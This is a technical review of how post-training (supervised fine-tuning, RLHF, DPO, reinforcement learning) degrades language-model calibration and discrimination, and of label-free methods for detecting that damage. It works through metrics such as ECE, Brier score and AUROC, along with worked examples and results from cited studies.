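# Detecting training-induced epistemic damage without ground-truth labels

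## Confidence, accuracy and epistemic damage

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Training can damage this calibration, leaving a model nearly certain of answers that are often wrong. Developers usually check for this by comparing confidence with an answer key, but no key exists for most of what people ask a deployed model. Label-free detection looks for the damage without a key, using the model's own outputs, other models, or the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

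Developers train these systems in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes two common stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for instance on an automatic check of a mathematical result. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, documents all these stages in that order.

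In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training tends to harm this calibration, even where accuracy improves. They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

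### Where a confidence number comes from

Confidence is any number that someone offers as the probability that an answer is correct. The most direct source is the model's token probabilities. A model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $a$, made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, to a question $x$:

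$$P(a \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores whatever their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, as *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. Both figures measure how readily the model writes those words, not how likely they are to be true. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two programs that the model CodeLlama wrote for the same task with similar average token confidence. One compares every pair of elements and passes its tests, while the other compares only neighbouring elements and fails.

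One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on almost any task, but the number changes with the phrasing of the prompt, and base models tend to be bad at it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) dropped prompted percentages from *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* because early experiments on pretrained models went poorly. Comparisons of stated confidence before and after post-training may therefore lack a usable baseline.

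Repeated sampling gives a third kind of number. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and its self-consistency is the fraction of samples that end in the same final answer. If seven of ten samples name Canberra, the self-consistency of "Canberra" is 0.7. For free text, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. Wang and colleagues use a second model to group answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

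The three numbers can differ for the same answer. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated percentages, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless we know which signal it refers to.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Writing $c$ for confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

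$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Eighty out of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. We can only check this for a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

In a finite test few answers share exactly the same confidence, so the usual practice is to sort them into bins, say 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

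$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

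Lower is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving the true probabilities.

Discrimination is a different property: the ability of a score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, with confidences $c^+$ and $c^-$. Then

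$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives its correct answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. This case is adapted from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of how psychologists score people's confidence in their own judgements. Model B gives every answer 0.6. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this second example to separate the two properties.

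| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six correct answers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean confidence | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.262 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For model A the gap is 0.1 on six answers and 0.8 on four, so it is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Yet in all 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence, and rejecting every answer below 0.85 would remove all the errors. Finding that threshold takes labels, however, because a confidence of 0.8 does not suggest that every answer at that level is wrong. Model B has no calibration error, but its confidence does not help identify its four mistakes.

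The choice of bins matters too. With two bins instead of ten, all of model A's answers fall together and its ECE drops to 0.26, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as secondary to the Brier score, partly so that a constant, uninformative score cannot look strong merely by matching the overall accuracy. On these ten answers the Brier score is not much protection, since model B still comes out slightly ahead. Fleming and Lau set out a decomposition that explains why:

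$$\text{BS} = \text{outcome variance} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}$$

The outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Model A has the maximum resolution, 0.24, but a miscalibration penalty of 0.262. Model B has zero for both. A single Brier score combines resolution and miscalibration, so it is safer to report them separately.

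Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritizing AUROC. They simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also discards 52% of the correct ones. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of what they find in the literature on factual questions, the loss is about 28%. The disagreement seems to be largely about how confidence scores will be used. A system that decides which answers to withhold needs scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, while a person weighing a high-stakes decision needs the score to match the probability that the answer is correct.

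Averaging can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose five of Model B's questions are about history and five are about chemistry, and it gets all the history questions right but only one chemistry question. With its confidence constant at 0.6, it is underconfident by 0.4 on history and overconfident by 0.4 on chemistry. These gaps cancel within the bin, so ECE stays at zero.

This happens with real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such regions in twelve base models on four benchmarks, using a learned map that places questions with similar calibration gaps close together. The search needed the correct answers and covered only base models, which have a better reputation for calibration than post-trained ones. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher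 than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. An unchanged ECE after training therefore does not rule out harm, because calibration may have worsened on chemistry questions while improving on history questions.

### Three forms of epistemic damage

"Epistemic damage" is a working term for a loss of calibration or discrimination that training causes. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) uses the nearest established phrase, "epistemic miscalibration", more narrowly, for wording whose assertiveness doesn't match the model's internal certainty. Epistemic damage takes at least three forms, which need different remedies.

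In the mildest kind of damage, training raises a model's confidence but largely preserves the ranking of its answers by confidence, so the result resembles model A. If labels are available, rescaling can undo much of this. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw scores by one number chosen to fit labelled questions. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.286 to 0.037.

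Training can also destroy the ranking, and rescaling cannot restore it. A good ECE after rescaling does not prove that the ranking survived, since the rescaled score may have ended up like model B's. Rathnasuriya and Yang found something close to this in four code-writing models. Rescaling brought confidence much nearer to the rate at which programs passed their tests, but the rescaled scores predicted little beyond the overall pass rate. This alone does not show that training caused the problem, because the ranking may never have been good. When they compared base and instruction-tuned versions in two of the model families, they found that tuning could raise certainty on failing programs without consistently improving how well it distinguished them from passing ones. Huang and colleagues did find a loss after instruction tuning, with the AUROC of a score based on how much sampled answers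 differ in meaning falling from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones.

In the remaining form, the model reports a confidence or a judgement that differs from what it internally represents. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. The answers often ranked AI texts as more human than the human ones, which a habit of answering "human" could not produce. On average, post-training made the answers worse at distinguishing the two. Post-training improved answers on a second task, judging whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes could detect truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did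 not reflect it, and post-training fixed this.

The same gap appears in confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on a model trained to forecast events had a much lower expected calibration error than the percentages the model stated. However, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimators of internal confidence to identical reasoning traces and got different results for how faithfully the wording matched that confidence. A model may have no single internal confidence value, in which case a finding of this kind holds only relative to the chosen estimator.

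### Judging a model and judging an answer

One of the two detection tasks is to decide whether training has damaged a model as a whole, on some population of questions. This requires a single judgment about many answers, and mistakes about individual answers can average out. It also requires knowing something about how the model behaved before the training, because a model that was always badly calibrated is unreliable but not damaged.

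The other task is to decide whether one particular answer is wrong. Rathnasuriya and Yang formalise it as a rule that takes a question, a candidate answer and a reliability score and returns either "accept" or "abstain". Errors in the score don't average out, because each decision concerns a single answer. The hard cases are wrong answers given with high confidence. Gorbett (2026) points out in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a model's own uncertainty scores fail on these cases.

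Confidence can estimate overall accuracy well without identifying individual errors, and vice versa. Model B's mean confidence equals its accuracy, but its confidence identifies none of its errors. Model A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but overstates its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Predictions about individual items can still be combined to estimate overall accuracy. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors item by item, then uses those predictions to estimate performance on new datasets. However, the second model learns from errors that someone has already labeled.

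### No labels, and labels from elsewhere

A label-free method judges the model on questions without using their correct answers. It may still use correct answers to other questions, or answers that someone graded before the model changed. Detecting damage is much easier with such labels than with none, but they help only if what they show about the model still holds for the new questions or after the change.

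Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled questions used for recalibration come from the same distribution as the test questions. When the mix of questions changes, one can sometimes reweight the old ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that this requires the relation between a question and its label to stay fixed and the old questions to cover the new ones. Post-training can break the first condition when the label records whether the model was right, because it changes the model's answers. The post-trained model may get a question wrong that the base model got right.

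Wang and colleagues measured a version of this problem across successive pretraining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They looked at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not, where knowing that a question is hard in general does not help. Self-consistency, which requires no training, and confidence estimators trained on earlier checkpoints both performed worse than estimators trained on the checkpoints being tested. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions, self-consistency nearly matched the estimator trained on the tested checkpoints over all questions, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.890. On questions where the model's correctness had changed, its AUROC was 0.760 against 0.825.

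Labels from one set of questions can be a very poor guide to a probe's reliability on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to tell when a video model has seen enough footage to answer. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, it was right 14% of the time with its original decision threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the benchmark itself. Whether changing the threshold helps depends on how common positive cases are in the new setting, which a deployer may not know.

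Calibration without labels still depends on familiar questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model without correct answers, but its statistical guarantee no longer holds when the test questions come from a different distribution than the calibration questions. The method still worked reasonably well in practice. When the two sets were in different languages, its average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

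## How post-training separates confidence from accuracy

Much of a base model's calibration comes from pretraining to minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that minimising this loss brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of example answers.

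Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a group. Each question has two plausible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of them. If the model gives A probability $q$, its average cross-entropy is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model that samples its answers at $q = 0.6$ is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and its average confidence in the sampled answers is also 52%. Training on rewards or preferences moves the optimum away from 0.6.

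### Reward models that favour confident wording

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that earn high rewards, usually with an algorithm called PPO. If confident wording earns a higher reward whether or not the answer is good, the language model will learn to use it.

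Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias by adding a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response in about 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When two copies of a preferred response differed only in this score, the reward model ArmoRM gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy in 89. For copies of rejected responses, the split was 2,598 to 374. When the rejected responses had high scores and the preferred ones had low scores, ArmoRM ranked the rejected response higher in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when there were no scores. A Tulu 2 model that can also serve as a reward model showed a much weaker bias, favouring the high-confidence copy only about 60% of the time.

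The effect of this bias on the language model is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama3-8B the ECE of stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B it rose in 8 of 12, mostly by less than 0.005. The falls seem to come largely from better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74% while its ECE dropped from 0.44 to 0.26. Both ECE values are close to the error rate, as happens when a model states almost full confidence every time. Its AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.51 before and 0.52 after.

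Ordinary PPO was also a weak test of the hypothesis, because its training prompts didn't include requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. Leng and colleagues ran another version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts included these requests, with the reward model unchanged. ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B, but in only 6 of 12 for Mistral-7B. The bias in reward models is well established, but the evidence that it makes the trained model overconfident is mixed.

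### Preference objectives that keep widening the gap

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. For a question $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives to $y_w$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for $y_l$. The function $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The quantity $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected response towards the preferred one. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative for every finite $\Delta$,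 so increasing $\Delta$ always lowers the loss on that pair.

Training can produce extreme probabilities even when people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the data reflect that split. The average loss is then lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives $\Delta \approx 8.5$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the two responses were equally likely at the start, the preferred one is now about 4,800 times as likely as the other. When a pair has only one judgement, no finite $\Delta$ minimises the loss.

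Preference collapse occurs when a model favours a response far more strongly than people do. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They measured an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 in four models after DPO or RLHF. They chose those models for their notably poor calibration and report that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated, so the range doesn't describe post-trained models in general.

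Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors on factual questions mainly to the ever-widening gap between preferred and rejected responses. The formula alone doesn't prove this, because the pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is about 75 times weaker at $\Delta = 50$ than at $\Delta = 0$. The gap can also grow because the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the preferred one becomes no more likely.

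In a more informative experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors, which rose to 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. When they capped the preference gap during training, the model made only 1,559 after eight passes, which suggests that the widening gap produces confident errors if training goes on long enough. The gap doesn't fully explain poor calibration, though, because even with the cap in place and accuracy steady at about 47.6%, ECE rose from 0.28 after one pass to 0.36 after ten.

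### Reinforcement learning and the most likely answer

Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Take the questions with answers A and B again, and give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is always to answer A. Accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, so by the usual standard training has worked, but confidence rises from 52% to 100%.

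PPO and the related algorithm GRPO limit the size of each update, but Xie and colleagues explain that many small updates towards a slightly better answer can still bring its probability close to 1. Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps $q$ below 1 but does not return it to 0.6.

Xie and colleagues saw the resulting all-or-nothing confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training ended with GRPO. They let the model look up a document whenever its confidence in its answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because so few confidence values lay between those thresholds. After they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

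### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Released models have usually gone through several of these stages. To measure the combined effect, Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.95 as a confident error.

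| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, and ECE rose as much as 15.5-fold (in Mistral-Nemo-12B). Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed 493 as real mistakes. The increases are so large partly because the base models gave few confident answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts, is easier to interpret. It was 3% to 4% for the base models, about what a confidence of 0.95 or more implies, and 11% to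 26% for the post-trained models.

The exact figures are uncertain, because a breakdown by benchmark gives different totals for the same models and questions. In the breakdown, confident errors in Qwen3-8B rise from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase rather than the 35-fold increase in the main results. Mistral-7B's accuracy even changes in opposite directions, falling from 52% to 42% in the main results but rising from about 36% to 48% in the breakdown. Confident errors rise roughly tenfold or more for every pair in both sets of results, so the increase seems real, but its size in any one model is much less certain.

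### How much of the rise comes from the chat template

The base and post-trained models also received different prompts. Assistant models normally receive the user's message in a chat template, which surrounds it with markers and role labels. Huang and colleagues replaced the template with a plain question-and-answer prompt for three post-trained models. Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 in the base model. LLaMA-3-8B's fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 924 to 378, compared with 92.

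The post-trained models therefore still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) Without the template, 51% of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for the "vast majority" of the increase.

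Even this split is rough. The base models' prompt included an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two worked examples, and the plain prompt had neither. The missing examples could have changed the length and form of the answers, and so their measured confidence. The test does show that some of the overconfidence is in the weights and that the prompt also has a large effect. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore requires keeping the prompt the same.

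### Whether predictable wording inflates the measure

The geometric mean covers every token in the output, including words that have nothing to do with the fact in question. If the first token decides the answer and the model is certain of all the others, the confidence of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{p} \approx p_1^{1/T}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the first token. Huang and colleagues use this approximation themselves, and it implies that a pure guess can pass their threshold. If $p_1$ is 0.5, a three-token answer has a confidence of 0.79, but a fourteen-token answer has a confidence of 0.952.

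Extra words can also lower the score when there are several natural ways to phrase them. Both effects may be at work in Zephyr, a post-trained version of Mistral-7B whose intermediate models are public. Supervised fine-tuning lengthened its answers from about 3 tokens to between 10 and 12 on average, and confident errors fell from 186 to 13. Huang and colleagues attribute this fall to the varied wording of full sentences. DPO then lengthened correct answers to 29 tokens and wrong ones to 41 on average, and confident errors rose to 655. A 41-token answer can score 0.95 even if its decisive token has a probability of only 0.12, as long as every other token has a probability of 1. The rise in confident errors may reflect greater certainty about facts, more predictable sentences, or both.

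Tülu 3, a post-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, gives a much cleaner test because its average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell at each stage, from 3.6 to 1.9. Predictable chat wording cannot explain much of this. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose from 4% to 13%.

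Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest proportional increase in Tülu 3, which seems to conflict with the idea that likelihood training keeps models calibrated. One plausible explanation is that matching the data helps calibration only if the data reflect what the model knows. Example dialogues mostly contain definite answers, even to questions on which the model being trained would have to guess.

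### Different damage at different points of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and their confidence can be useful at one point in the chain and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught one version to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded another for correct final answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies the target probabilities for each token.

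Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They tested whether the model's confidence before reasoning was higher on problems it would solve than on problems it would fail. For confidence after reasoning, they compared a vote among all the sampled solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
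|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, with an AUROC well below 0.5. After it finished its solutions, however, its confidence was more useful than any other model's. Its confidence in correct and incorrect solutions was nearly the same at first and diverged as it settled on an approach. The distilled model showed almost the opposite pattern. At the start, its confidence was the best at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in its incorrect solutions than in its correct ones.

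In the fine-tuned model, confidence stayed fairly consistently higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, so bad solutions could be abandoned early. With early stopping, token use fell to 30% and accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. Among completed solutions, the confidence of correct and incorrect ones still overlapped too much to improve the final vote.

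Measuring confidence only over the part of the reasoning where it is reliable helps somewhat. For the reinforcement-learning model, using confidence from the last 40% of each solution raised the filtered vote's accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3%. For the distilled model, using the first 60% raised it from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the ordinary vote. But Li and colleagues found these intervals by comparing correct and incorrect solutions on AIME 2024. Someone without an answer key would not know which part of the reasoning to use, or that higher confidence had come to indicate a wrong answer.

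The study covers only mathematics and one 7B model, and the two AIME sets have 30 problems each. It measures ranking, not calibration, and its starting model had already been instruction-tuned. It can therefore show how the three methods differ, but not the total damage relative to a base model.

### Training that improves confidence

Post-training can also improve how well confidence tracks accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on seven tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. This improvement used labels, since the training data included correct answers and examples in which the model judged its own answers.

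Xie and colleagues report in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their measurements only partly support this. ECE improved, falling to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. AUROC barely moved with GRPO and fell to 0.785 with DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which mostly fits the accuracy gains of 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair the damage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes it, because the model had already gone through GRPO before the experiment began.

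Xiao and colleagues got a similar result with 3,000 labelled multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the correct answers cut ECE in their four models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. On a benchmark outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. But the same kind of loss can harm calibration if training goes too far. When they also trained on the text of the questions, without a penalty for calibration error, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor.

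A model can also learn to state its confidence more accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question, measured their self-consistency, and calculated how often answers with that level of self-consistency were correct. They then trained the model to state this figure as its confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with little change in accuracy.

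The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training data. ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but not statistically significantly. Also training the model to compare its confidence in two questions lowered ECE to 0.15 on both legal and medical questions.

Leng and colleagues avoid correct answers altogether by changing the reward. They remove the stated confidence from a response, score what is left, and compute

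$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A response one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and a response one point below average loses 0.8. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, ECE was 0.046 with this reward and 0.173 with ordinary PPO. AUROC was 0.58 with both, so the method improved the level of confidence without helping to identify errors. It also treats an above-average reward as a sign of correctness. A persuasive wrong answer would still earn more when the model sounds sure of it.

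Whether post-training helps or harms can depend on the comparison. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that instruction tuning brought Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence closer to its uncertainty when it answered directly, though that uncertainty may be a poor guide to accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that answer probabilities in three other pairs of base and instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated after tuning, while accuracy changed little.

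Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, as Xiao and colleagues note. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence clustered around 85% to 95% before Steyvers and colleagues retrained it. There is little evidence for newer commercial models, because the documentation that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked lacked calibration results. Among the smaller models, calibration varies widely by model and by task. Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.025 for the post-trained GLM-4-9B on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.295 for Gemma-3-4B. On trivia questions without supporting documents, GLM-4-9B's ECE was 0.315.

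## What unlabelled outputs can and cannot reveal

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.9. ECE is 0 if 900 of the answers are correct and 0.3 if only 600 are. The questions, answers and confidences are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses nothing else gives the same result. An estimate of 0.15 has the smallest worst-case error across the two cases, but it is still wrong by 0.15 in each. Collecting more samples or reading the model's activations doesn't help by itself, because these could also be identical in both cases, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

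Even if we also knew the overall accuracy, we could not determine calibration or AUROC. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 500 with a confidence of 0.85, and we know that 900 of the 1,000 are correct. If 475 of the more confident answers and 425 of the less confident ones are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.64. If those two counts are swapped, its ECE is 0.1 and its AUROC is 0.36, which is worse than chance.

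### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is right on average, and approaches the true accuracy as answers accumulate, if the model is calibrated on the new data. The core of the proof is to average the definition of calibration over all answers, which gives

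$$P(\text{correct}) = E[C]$$

The same assumption gives a confidence interval if we treat each answer as independently correct with probability $C$. For 1,000 answers with $C = 0.9$, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. If only 600 answers are correct, the accuracy is 60%, far outside the interval, and more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Average confidence minus accuracy is the model's average overconfidence, so using average confidence to estimate accuracy assumes that the quantity we want to measure is zero. In one of their simulations, Kivimäki and colleagues drew the correctness of each prediction at random, using its confidence as the probability. Average confidence tracked a fall in accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. This checks the mathematics, but it can't test the assumption because the simulation was built to satisfy it.

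Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) describe in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extends the idea to other measures, such as the share of positive predictions that are correct. It adds up confidences to estimate how many predictions of each kind are right. A similar sum estimates how many wrong answers a system would let through if it accepted every answer with a confidence of at least $t$:

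$$\text{estimated wrong answers accepted} = \sum_{C_i \ge t} (1 - C_i)$$

With our 1,000 answers and a threshold of 0.8, the estimate is 100 wrong answers in both worlds, although one world has 400. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists a second assumption behind CBPE, that the relation between inputs and correct labels does not change. In preliminary experiments on other datasets, CBPE was less accurate when this relation had changed.

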